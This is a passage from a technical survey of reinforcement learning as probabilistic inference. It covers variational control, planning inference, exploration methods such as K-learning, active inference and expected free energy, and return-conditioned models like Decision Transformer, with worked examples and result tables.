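Levine's remedy is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the best match. He restricts the search to distributions of the form

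q(episode) = p(s₁) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

The policy π is free, while the dynamics stay as they really are. To see why this matters, consider an arbitrary distribution q over the action and the outcome in a problem with one decision. Finding the best match to the posterior means maximising

E[reward] + H(action) − E[KL(q(outcome | action) ‖ p(outcome | action))]

where all the averages are under q and H is entropy. Exact inference may change the outcome probabilities if it pays the divergence in the last term. For the gamble, that is a good bargain. Making a win almost certain costs 1.20 nats and raises the expected reward from −2 to 5, so the gamble is worth 3.80, compared with 1 for the safe action. With fixed dynamics, this purchase is impossible. The last term is always zero, the gamble is worth −2, and the best policy is

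π(a) ∝ exp(expected reward of a)

The safe action then gets a probability of exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(−2)) = 0.95.

Exact conditioning exponentiates the reward of each outcome and then averages over the random outcomes, whereas the corrected version averages before exponentiating. In problems with more steps, the same change replaces log E[exp V(s′)] with E[V(s′)], which gives maximum-entropy control for environments with random transitions.

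| Method | Value of the gamble | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning on exp(reward) | 3.80 | 0.06 | −1.83 |
| Same variable, dynamics fixed | −2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Variational inference normally aims to approximate the true posterior as closely as possible. Here the corrected distribution is 2.81 nats away from it, and the decision is better for that distance, because a closer match would have to assume that gambles turn out better than they do under the true dynamics. Levine finds it "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" that fixing the dynamics departs from the standard machinery of graphical models, though he shows that it is a recognised form of variational inference. The joint distribution of actions, outcomes and rewards doesn't specify which of these the decision-maker can choose, so Levine adds that information by restricting q. Models that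 predict actions from a high target return can suffer from the same optimism when they lack such a restriction.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) derives several standard algorithms from this framework. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy in the direction that raises the variational objective. Q-learning trains a function to approximate the logarithm of the backward message, and soft actor-critic combines the two approaches. Some planning algorithms differ only in how they define success. MPPI uses the exponential of the return, while the cross-entropy method counts any return above a threshold as success, as in the earlier example of conditioning on a return of at least 1.

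Millidge and colleagues also distinguish iterative inference, which computes a new answer for each situation, from amortised inference, which trains a function once to give answers directly. Most planners are iterative and most learned policies are amortised. On this account, a policy network and a planner can approximate the same posterior and differ mainly in when they do the computation.

### The entropy term for planning

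Levine fixed the dynamics by hand. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku show how planning differs from the established types of inference. Marginal inference sums over all possible episodes. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable episode. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over what might happen. Planning, as they define it, finds the best policy, which can respond to events as they occur.

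Their theorem puts all four in the form

maximise over q: (1/λ) × [−energy(q) + entropy term(q)]

Here q is a distribution over states and actions, and λ is a positive number that sets the attitude to risk. The energy is the same in every case. With its sign reversed, it is

E[log p(s₁) + ∑ (log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + λ × reward)]

averaged under q. Only the entropy terms differ:

Marginal: H(s₁) + ∑ H(sₜ₊₁, aₜ | sₜ)

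Planning: H(s₁) + ∑ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Marginal MAP: H(s₁) + ∑ [H(sₜ₊₁, aₜ | sₜ) − H(aₜ)]

MAP: 0

The planning term leaves out the entropy of the action, H(aₜ | sₜ). The proof starts from marginal inference and adds the policy as a factor to optimise. The best policy equals q's own distribution over actions, so the factor contributes −H(aₜ | sₜ), which cancels the action entropy in the marginal formula. This planner therefore gets no entropy bonus for acting randomly. Maximum-entropy control lies between planning and marginal inference because it gives the action entropy a partial weight of α × λ. When α = 1/λ, the weight is 1 and maximum-entropy control coincides with marginal inference, which then solves this generalised maximum-entropy problem exactly, even when the dynamics are stochastic.

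Since the energy is the same for all four, comparing the entropy terms is enough to rank the best achievable values:

MAP ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal

If all outcomes are certain, the first three are equal, so searching for the most probable episode, as Attias did, is a sound way to plan in predictable environments. When outcomes are uncertain, marginal MAP gives the closest lower bound of the usual types, but it is hard to compute, even for simple chains of states where exact planning is easy.

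The entropy term alone does not remove the optimism about luck. At λ = 1, the planning version still values the gamble at 3.80 and picks it. The quantity that it maximises is

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × return)]

which favours risk for any positive λ. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku rewrite the objective in a way that shows what λ does:

E[return] − (1/λ) × (KL divergence of q's dynamics from the true dynamics)

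The objective thus penalises q by 1/λ for each nat spent on assuming better luck than the true dynamics give. At λ = 1, the penalty is small enough that q favours the gamble. As λ approaches 0, the penalty grows without bound and q has to keep the true dynamics, which is the restriction that Levine imposed by hand. The problem then becomes a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and its solution gives the highest expected return.

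For the safe/risky problem, the value of the gamble changes with λ as follows:

| Risk parameter λ | Value of the gamble | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | −2 | Safe |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | Safe |
| 0.26 | about 1 | Either |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | Risky |
| 1 | 3.80 | Risky |

The switch happens at a λ of about 0.26, where 0.3 × exp(4λ) + 0.7 × exp(−6λ) = 1. This value depends on the units of reward, so if every return were ten times larger, the switch would happen at about 0.026.

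### Tests of planning inference

Exact planning requires too much computation when a state consists of many separate variables, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. For these problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku developed value belief propagation (VBP), in which neighbouring variables exchange local messages until the messages settle. VBP is approximate, and the messages are not guaranteed to settle.

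The first test used 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. Each had four time steps and a single reward for getting one variable into a target state by the end. When the dynamics were very noisy, VBP chose better actions than even the exact versions of the other types of inference. When there was little noise, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than VBP. This fits the theory, since all three methods aim at the same answer when the dynamics are predictable, but VBP only approximates it while the other two compute it exactly.

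Another test isolates the ability to react. An agent must end a short episode at a goal location, and a dial controls how its moves work. With the dial at the top, the agent can reach the goal in one move from any other location, but the right move depends on where it is. With the dial at the bottom, any move from another location leads to the goal. Turning the dial also sends the agent to a random location away from the goal. Finishing at the goal earns a reward of 1 if the dial is at the top and 0.33 if it is lower.

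VBP left the dial at the top, waited, and jumped to the goal at the last moment for a reward of 1. The marginal MAP planner spent its first five moves turning the dial to the bottom and received 0.33. It made a new plan at every step, but this did not make up for evaluating each plan as a fixed sequence of actions, which leaves out the benefit of looking first and choosing later. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

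The differences were smaller on established benchmarks. The researchers used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems per domain and 30 simulated runs per problem. They measured noise on a scale from 0, where every outcome is certain, to 1. VBP was competitive with the best existing methods in the four domains that scored below 0.05. In the two noisier domains, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23), it clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, the strongest planner based on marginal MAP. All six domains were less noisy than the random problems in which VBP beat every other method, so the evidence for its largest advantage comes only from very small artificial problems.

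### When the agent does not know its environment

So far, the planner has had a correct world model. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to learn how its environment works, and its actions determine what it learns. O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the usual framing leaves out this learning. It puts the agent's best estimate of each reward into the exponential without accounting for how uncertain that estimate is.

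Their main example has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N always give 0.999. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time. The agent considers these equally likely and can find out which is true by trying action 2 once. If many episodes remain, it should do this immediately. Compared with taking action 1, at worst it gets 3 less in a single episode, and at best it gets 1 more in every episode from then on.

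Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the usual framing, uses the average reward of action 2, which is 0. It picks action 2 with a probability of about 0.04 when there are ten actions and 0.004 when there are 100. Giving reward more weight, by multiplying it by β = 3 before taking the exponential, lowers the probability with ten actions to 0.006.

O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the agent's beliefs before each episode and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to N, even with the best setting of β.

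Their fix, K-learning, averages exp(β × value) over the environments the agent considers possible. At β = 1, action 2 gets a weight of (exp(2) + exp(−2)) / 2 = 3.76, more than the 2.72 for action 1. With ten actions and β = 3, the agent tries action 2 with probability about 0.53. Its average regret is at most 2.2, regardless of the number of actions.

This is the same optimistic average that made exact conditioning favor the risky action in the safe/risky problem. Optimism does harm there because a win today doesn't change the odds tomorrow. Here the uncertainty is about a fixed fact that the agent can learn, so optimism is often useful: an agent that finds a good action can use it in every later episode.

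For longer problems, K-learning adds a bonus of σ²β/2n to the estimated reward of each action in each state, then solves the usual soft recursion. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and σ is a constant that reflects how uncertain the rewards are. The best known bound on K-learning's regret matches that of Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the algorithms on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right every time to reach it. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well on large grids, while soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with grid size. The pattern was the same when small neural networks replaced the tables of values.

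O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the usual framing perform very well in tasks where exploration is not the bottleneck. Linzner and Koeppl add that planning with known dynamics involves no trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The objection therefore applies to treating learning as inference, not to the results for a known world model.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the invented success variable with a real event. It defines a state and action as optimal if the best policy for the true environment would visit them. The agent doesn't know the true environment, so this event has an ordinary Bayesian probability.

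A chain of L states illustrates the definition. At each state, the agent can leave with no reward or move right for a tiny penalty. The last state gives a reward of either 1 in every episode or −1 in every episode, with equal probability. In every state along the way, moving right is therefore the best action with probability one half. An agent that samples its action from that probability at each state usually leaves early and needs on the order of 2 to the power L episodes to reach the end, and soft Q-learning does no better.

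Yet dropping out halfway is never optimal, because the agent should leave at the start if the prize is bad and go all the way if it is good. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore condition each choice on the assumption that all earlier actions were optimal. After one move to the right, only the good prize is consistent with that assumption, so the agent continues to the end. It gets there after two episodes on average, the same as Thompson sampling.

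Computing these probabilities exactly is too hard in most problems. Tarbouriech and colleagues' method, VAPOR, approximates them by convex optimisation, which computers can do reliably. It gives each state-action pair its own bonus of at most σ√(−2 log P), where P is the probability that the best policy visits that pair and σ now measures uncertainty about the pair's reward. On the chain, VAPOR reaches the end in the first episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove a regret bound for the version that uses tables, and report that the separate bonuses also helped a neural-network version on DeepSea and Atari games. Active inference instead adds expected information gain directly to each plan's score.

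## Active inference: goals written as expected observations

Active inference began as a theory of the brain. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed that perception and action both serve to keep an organism's observations close to what its model predicts. The theory has no separate reward. An animal that needs to stay warm has a model in which it is usually warm, and it acts to make the model right.

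### Variational free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), where P is the agent's own model. Computing it exactly means averaging over everything that could have caused the observation, which is usually too much work. In Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel's *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), the agent instead minimises variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to compute. Write s for the hidden state of the world and Q(s) for the agent's beliefs about it. Then

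F = E[log Q(s) − log P(o, s)] = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o)

where the average is under Q. The first term on the right is the distance from the agent's beliefs to the correct posterior, and the second is the surprise.

Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or the right cupboard, and a smell comes from the left. The smell has probability 0.8 if the food is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right, so its overall probability under the model is 0.5 and its surprise is 0.69 nats. If the agent keeps its even beliefs, F is 0.92. If it moves to the correct posterior, F falls to 0.69. Perception can't lower F any further, because changing beliefs about the cupboards doesn't change the probability of the smell under the model.

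The agent can reduce surprise itself only by acting to get different observations. If its model gives feeling warm a probability of 0.9 and feeling cold 0.1, feeling cold has a surprise of 2.30 nats and feeling warm 0.11, so the agent has a reason to turn on the heating. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, treat preferred outcomes as prior beliefs and define the value of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability. The preference can be simple. In *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark based on a Pong-like game, it is a Gaussian over one observation channel, a collision signal with a target value of 1.

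### Looking before acting

A planner cannot compute F for observations that have not arrived yet. It can average over the observations that it predicts under a plan u, which gives the expected free energy:

G(u) = −E[log P(o | c)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, u) ‖ Q(s | u))]

Here P(o | c) is the preferred distribution over observations, and lower scores are better. The first term, the pragmatic part, is low when the plan is expected to lead to preferred observations. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the observations would change the agent's beliefs. If the agent is also unsure of fixed facts about how its world works, it can gain information about those too, which researchers call novelty.

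The same quantity has another form:

G(u) = KL(Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c)) + E[H(o | s)]

The divergence is called risk. The other term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

Now put the food in one of four cupboards, with equal probabilities, and leave a note on the table saying which. The agent's preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.8 to being fed and 0.2 to being unfed, and it has no other preferences. It scores one action at a time:

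| Action | Pragmatic cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Open a cupboard at random | 1.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Do nothing | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

Reading the note leaves the agent unfed, which carries a penalty of −log 0.2 = 1.61, but it also settles a question with four equally likely answers, which reduces the penalty by log 4 = 1.39. So the agent reads the note. It then has nothing more to learn about the food, and opening the right cupboard has a penalty of 0.22, compared with 1.61 for every other action. Without the information term, the agent would open a cupboard at random and find the food a quarter of the time.

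Even though goals and information are measured in the same unit, the strength of the preference determines how much information is worth. If the preferred probability of being fed rises above about 0.96, this agent ignores the note and opens a cupboard at random. *JAXbounce* also multiplies the pragmatic term by an explicit weight of 5.

A weak preference causes a different problem. Suppose one cupboard certainly contains food and another contains it with probability 0.8. The certain cupboard scores 0.22. The uncertain one scores 0 because its predicted outcomes match the preferred distribution exactly, so the agent chooses it. Raising the preferred probability of food to 0.95 corrects this choice, and the agent still reads the note in the earlier problem, but the theory doesn't determine that number.

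In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show that active inference maximises reward only when its preferences put all their weight on the trajectories with the highest reward. Even then, the standard scheme can guarantee the best action only when it plans a single step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Sophisticated inference, a recursive version in which the agent also works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation, can find the best action over any finite horizon.

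Friston and colleagues argue that no value function of states can produce information-seeking, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes. They are right about functions of states, but a planner can also assign values to beliefs. If the agent has two moves and its only goal is to have eaten by the end, reading the note and then opening the cupboard it names always succeeds, while opening two cupboards succeeds half the time. A planner that can represent "open whichever cupboard the note names" will therefore read the note even without a bonus for information.

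The bonus is therefore most useful to planners that do not look that far ahead. It also rewards useless knowledge. If the agent's model included the weather, reading a second note that revealed which of eight equally likely kinds of weather to expect tomorrow would gain 2.08 nats, so the hungry agent would read that note first.

### Where the value goes into the model

Active inference and the optimality variables of the previous section both treat reward as a log probability, but only active inference produces an information-gain term. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) ask why in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. Some of the apparent differences between the two approaches are conventions. For example, active inference usually evaluates fixed plans and control as inference usually learns policies, but Millidge and colleagues rewrite each in the other's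 form.

The difference that remains is where the value enters. An optimality variable is an extra part of the model, and the rest of the model still describes the world accurately. Active inference puts the preference into the distribution of the observations themselves. One can see the effect by writing the biased model in two ways:

preference in the prior: P̃(o) × P(s | o)

preference in the likelihood: P̃(o | s) × P(s)

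In both cases, the planner minimises the average of log Q(s) minus the logarithm of the biased model. With the preference in the prior, this leaves log Q(s) − log P(s | o), whose average is the negative information gain, so the planner seeks observations that will change its beliefs about the state. With the preference in the likelihood, it leaves KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)). If the agent predicts states with the true dynamics, this term is zero and the planner gets no reward for learning. Millidge and colleagues show that this second version is equivalent to using optimality variables in a problem where the agent can see the state.

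An agent using control as inference explores at random, through an entropy term that favours varied actions. In the kitchen, it would open cupboards more or less evenly and have no special reason to pick up the note. Millidge and colleagues' extension to hidden states adds a term that favours states with clear observations, which still differs from favouring observations that would change the agent's beliefs.

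### Writing the score as ordinary inference

Expected free energy has an awkward place in a theory that is supposed to explain everything by the minimisation of variational free energy. Perception uses F, while planning uses a different quantity, usually computed by a special search procedure. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, bring the two together by multiplying the model by three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors. One favours plans that keep many future states possible, another favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would teach the agent about unknown parameters. Their proof shows that the variational free energy of the enlarged model is

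F = E[G(u)] + complexity + constant

where complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs about the future from the original predictive model.

The result lets a planner use standard optimisation methods instead of a special search. It is weaker as an explanation of why an agent should minimise G. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts, but the priors here depend on the posterior they help determine, so the computation has to find beliefs and priors that agree with each other. Nuijten and colleagues also say they constructed the priors to produce the formula, rather than choosing them as intuitive preferences.

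Their experiments compare three objectives. The first multiplies the model by a distribution over preferred states and then performs ordinary marginal inference. The second adds the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku, which removes the bonus for varied actions. The third replaces that correction with the epistemic priors. The experiments also include two established active inference planners for comparison where they can run.

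In the T-maze, a reward is in the left or right arm, and a cue in a side passage shows which. The Reactivity Maze extends Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku's dial problem. The agent must use a cue to learn which of two goals is correct, then respond to where it happens to land. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one, and 0.33 for a safe alternative. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the nine squares around it.

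| Method | T-maze success | Reactivity Maze reward | Reactivity Maze cue visits | DoorKey success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 48% | 0.33 | 0% | 4% |
| Planning correction | 52% | 0.18 | 0% | 89% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 0.56 | 66% | Cannot run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | Cannot run |

A distribution over preferred states, multiplied into the model, has the same mathematical form as an optimality variable with probability exp(reward). Calling this distribution a preference prior did not make the agent in the first row seek information; it never visited the cue in either maze. The information-seeking came from the additional terms.

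Standard expected free energy planning did well in the T-maze but skipped the cue in about a third of Reactivity Maze episodes. It scores fixed action sequences, a limitation *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also points out, so it undervalues a cue for the same reason the marginal MAP planner failed the original dial problem. In DoorKey, the agent sees the key and door as it moves around, and the epistemic priors did not change the success rate. The agent with only the planning correction finished slightly sooner, averaging about 27 steps compared with 31.

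### Why planning needs its own correction

Even with G in a variational objective, marginal inference can still favour a plan by assuming that chance events will turn out well, as described in the previous section. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that the epistemic priors don't remove this problem, and that planning with expected free energy needs two separate sets of corrections.

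They start by rewriting the epistemic priors as entropy terms. Let x be the state, u the action, y the observation and θ the unknown parameters. At each step, the priors add

2H(y | x, θ) − H(x′ | x, u) − H(y | x)

to the free energy that the planner minimises, where x′ is the next state. One copy of H(y | x, θ) penalises ambiguity. The other combines with −H(y | x) to reward novelty, since the difference between the two is the information that an observation carries about θ. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku's planning correction adds one more term, H(u | x).

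The three test environments separate ambiguity from novelty. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes, and a scan makes all its later readings almost exact. In RockSample, it can check which of three rocks are valuable, but each check gives only one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, a scan sharpens the agent's sense of nearby dangers for a single step, and it must combine readings from several places to locate them. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes:

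| Corrections | Frozen Lake success | RockSample reward | Wumpus World success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and dynamics | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier heuristic, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier heuristic matches the full method in Frozen Lake because a scan there makes the agent's future observations less ambiguous. In RockSample, the only benefit of a check is what the agent learns about the rock. Under every method without the novelty term, the agent walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1, whereas under the full method it checked the rocks and collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones.

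These experiments provide good evidence for the novelty term but little evidence about the planning correction. Every method except the first includes the correction, so none tests the epistemic terms without it. The earlier paper did test that combination, which scored 100 per cent in the Reactivity Maze. The main support for the planning correction is therefore the proof.

The baselines also leave out planners that assign values to beliefs. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 to test such a planner. RockSample has only eight possible arrangements of good and bad rocks, and it is unclear whether the new method can compete on larger problems. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and Nuijten and colleagues had to tune a damping parameter separately for each environment.

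### The dark room

Critics of the theory have repeatedly asked why organisms that minimise surprise don't look for a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle. The standard reply, set out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Most animals expect to be fed, watered and moving about, so they would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. In the kitchen example, doing nothing has the worst score of the three actions.

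Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), add that an agent planning over a long enough period will leave the room to gain information, even if this brings more surprise in the short term. This explains why an agent would explore a new place, but not why people replay a favourite song when they already know how it goes, an example from the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone.

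In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein considers the dark room a serious problem. Klein finds that solutions based on predictive coding, the theory that higher levels of the brain send predictions downwards and receive only the errors, either conflict with the evidence or require too much computation. Klein thinks the free energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

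A later note in *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020), explains part of the difficulty with the example of someone who opens the front door, sees an elephant in the living room and has to revise their model quickly. If the error signal carries little information, the brain needs many rounds of guessing, but if it carries enough to identify the elephant at once, the brain could have sent a description of the elephant with the same amount of information. This objection concerns how brains work, so an engineer who uses expected free energy to control a robot can ignore it.

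### Whether a preference can be a belief

A different objection, which applies to machines as well as brains, is that beliefs and desires seem to respond to evidence in opposite ways. We should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but we try to change the world when it doesn't match a desire.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that there is no essential difference between goals and beliefs. An organism makes optimistic predictions about itself, and its confidence in each prediction, called precision, helps determine whether it acts to fulfil the prediction or revises it. A hunger striker temporarily gives more precision to a political commitment than to the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics but does badly may lower her expectations, so that what worked as a goal becomes more like an ordinary belief.

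Sun and Firestone object in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that a prediction counts as optimistic only because the agent wants it to come true. An ascetic and a party-goer have different optimistic predictions because they have different desires, so the theory still relies on desires under another name. They also point to predictions that people try to falsify. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight might carry less cash. If predictions worked as goals, expecting to drink too much should make that person drink more.

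The formula for expected free energy can handle this case. The forecast of heavy drinking belongs in Q(o | u), the distribution over what will probably happen under each plan, and the wish to stay sober belongs in P(o | c). Carrying less cash brings the first distribution closer to the second. But this answer grants Sun and Firestone most of what they asked for, because for planning it keeps the old distinction between belief and desire, written as two distributions over the same observations. The agent must update the first to fit the evidence and keep the second even when the evidence goes against it, or it would stop wanting food after a few hungry days.

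The notation can also describe almost any goal. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) states that any scheme that optimises an objective can be recast as minimising surprise, by specifying the optimal values as the agent's preferences. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the claim that it minimises surprise until someone says what its preferences are and where they came from. Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that organisms learn many of their goals from habit and from other people, in the same way that they learn beliefs. This is an empirical claim, and it could be right even if planning always needs two distributions.

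Treating preferences as predictions helps engineers mostly in a practical way, because goals, beliefs and information all become terms in one objective that existing inference software can optimise. The drawback is that the preferred distribution has to express both what the agent wants and how much it would give up to learn something. The cupboard examples show how easily a single number can be wrong for one of them.

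### Goal-models

The AI researcher Richard Ngo returned to the idea in a February 2026 post called *On Goal-Models*. Ngo proposes to describe an intelligent agent's goals with a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as a world-model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. This lets us talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving towards the goal. Ngo calls the idea inchoate. He is also dissatisfied with defining either kind of model by the observations it predicts, which he compares to defining a parliament by the laws it produces. He is more interested in how the many partial models inside an agent reach agreement.

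Ngo mainly contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow". A utility function gives a number to every possible world, usually based on a few simple features. He calls goal-models "local but deep". An architect with a cathedral in mind knows in detail how its parts should fit together and can keep correcting the design, but might not be able to say whether a 40 per cent chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 60 per cent chance of another.

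However, if a goal-model is a probability distribution, it does contain a utility function, because −log P(o | c) assigns a penalty to every outcome the model covers. So Ngo's contrast must be about how an agent stores and uses its goals. One commenter on the post compares it to the difference between a program and a table of all its outputs. The architect can use the detailed ideal without computing a table of every outcome's utility.

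Ngo accepts that this kind of steering works best close to the goal. A student who wants to run a large company cannot get there by constant small corrections and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. To do that, the student has to forecast what each plan would lead to, and picturing the desired end state does not provide that forecast. Another commenter suggests the decision transformer as a simple working model of goals without a utility function. It predicts what an agent would do given that things eventually went well.

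## Decision Transformer: predicting the actions that precede a high return

The decision transformer replaces planning with supervised learning. A network learns to reproduce the actions recorded in past episodes, given the situation and the return that followed. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high return, and the network predicts the actions that usually precede it. This return-conditioned model estimates P(action | situation, return) directly, without a separate world model.

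### From commands to tokens

Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the basic idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards, whereas his network takes a desired reward as input, in a command such as "get this much reward within this much time", and outputs an action. Any stretch of past experience can serve as a training example, because its reward and duration are known afterwards. A run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. After training, the user can ask for more reward than the network has ever obtained and hope that it generalises.

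Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything out. They wrote each episode as a sequence with three tokens per step:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here Rₜ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. If an episode has rewards of 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The network takes the most recent steps as input (30 or 50 in the Atari experiments) and outputs an action for each state. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded actions. The input for each prediction excludes later states and actions, but the return-to-go shows how much reward the rest of the episode will bring.

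At run time the return is still unknown, so the user enters a target, say 5. The network outputs an action, the program carries it out, and the environment produces a reward of 2 and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, enters 3 as the next return-to-go, and runs the network again to get the next action.

Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer is appealing because it has no value function, and so no value errors to exploit. Most offline methods learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state or action. They usually train it by bootstrapping, which means correcting the estimate for one state with the estimate for the next, so errors can spread from state to state. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one whose value is overestimated.

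They compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method, and with plain imitation of all the recorded behaviour:

| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Pong (Atari) | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Simulated running and hopping, average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

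A score of 100 matches a professional player in the Atari games and an expert policy in the running tasks. In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. It gets a reward only at the end, which makes it hard to assign credit for picking up the key through bootstrapping.

Simply imitating the best episodes can produce part of this success. When Chen and colleagues imitated only the successful Key-to-Door episodes, they reached a success rate of 95.1 per cent. On the running tasks and a related reaching task, imitating the best tenth of the data gave an average score of 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. With plenty of data, then, the return token did little more than pick out the good episodes. On the small Atari datasets, keeping only the best tenth discarded too much data and scored 28.5 on Breakout, whereas Decision Transformer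 could also learn from the poor episodes.

### Why a high target does not give a high average

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out what such a model learns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* With unlimited data and perfect training, its policy is

π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where β is the policy that produced the recordings and R is the target. This is Bayes' rule again. An action gains probability if it often led to exactly the target return, and its average return appears nowhere in the formula.

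In the safe/risky problem, with past actions chosen by coin toss, the results depend heavily on the target:

| Target return | Probability of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 0 | −2 |
| At least 1 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking for a return of exactly 1 gives the best policy, because no gamble returns 1. But the user has to know that 1 is the best achievable average return. This is the value of the starting state, and the method was supposed to work without that value.

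Sometimes no target return makes the model reliably choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which every episode returns 0 or 1. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, a bad action does so with probability 0.1, and the recorded policy chose the bad action nine times in ten. Successes then came equally often from each action, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. With a target of 1, the model therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, which is better than it does with a target of 0 but below the 0.9 average from always taking the good action.

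The three-action gamble from Paster and colleagues shows the same failure in a trained network. They recorded 100,000 steps of random play and tried a range of target returns. Decision Transformer's best average return was −0.02, while CQL learned to take the safe action every time and earned 1. They also increased the data from 250,000 frames to 5 million in a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The return-conditioned model did not improve, because the error is in the distribution the network learns.

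### When the method works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that rests on three conditions. The dynamics must be nearly deterministic, so that the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε. The data must cover the target, which means that the recorded policy achieved it with probability at least α from every starting state. And the targets must be consistent, falling by exactly the reward received at each step, as they do in Decision Transformer. If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

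ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With ten steps and an ε of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible return of 10 if one in ten recorded episodes hit the target. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing. When ε is zero and the target is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal as long as that return appears in the data, however rarely.

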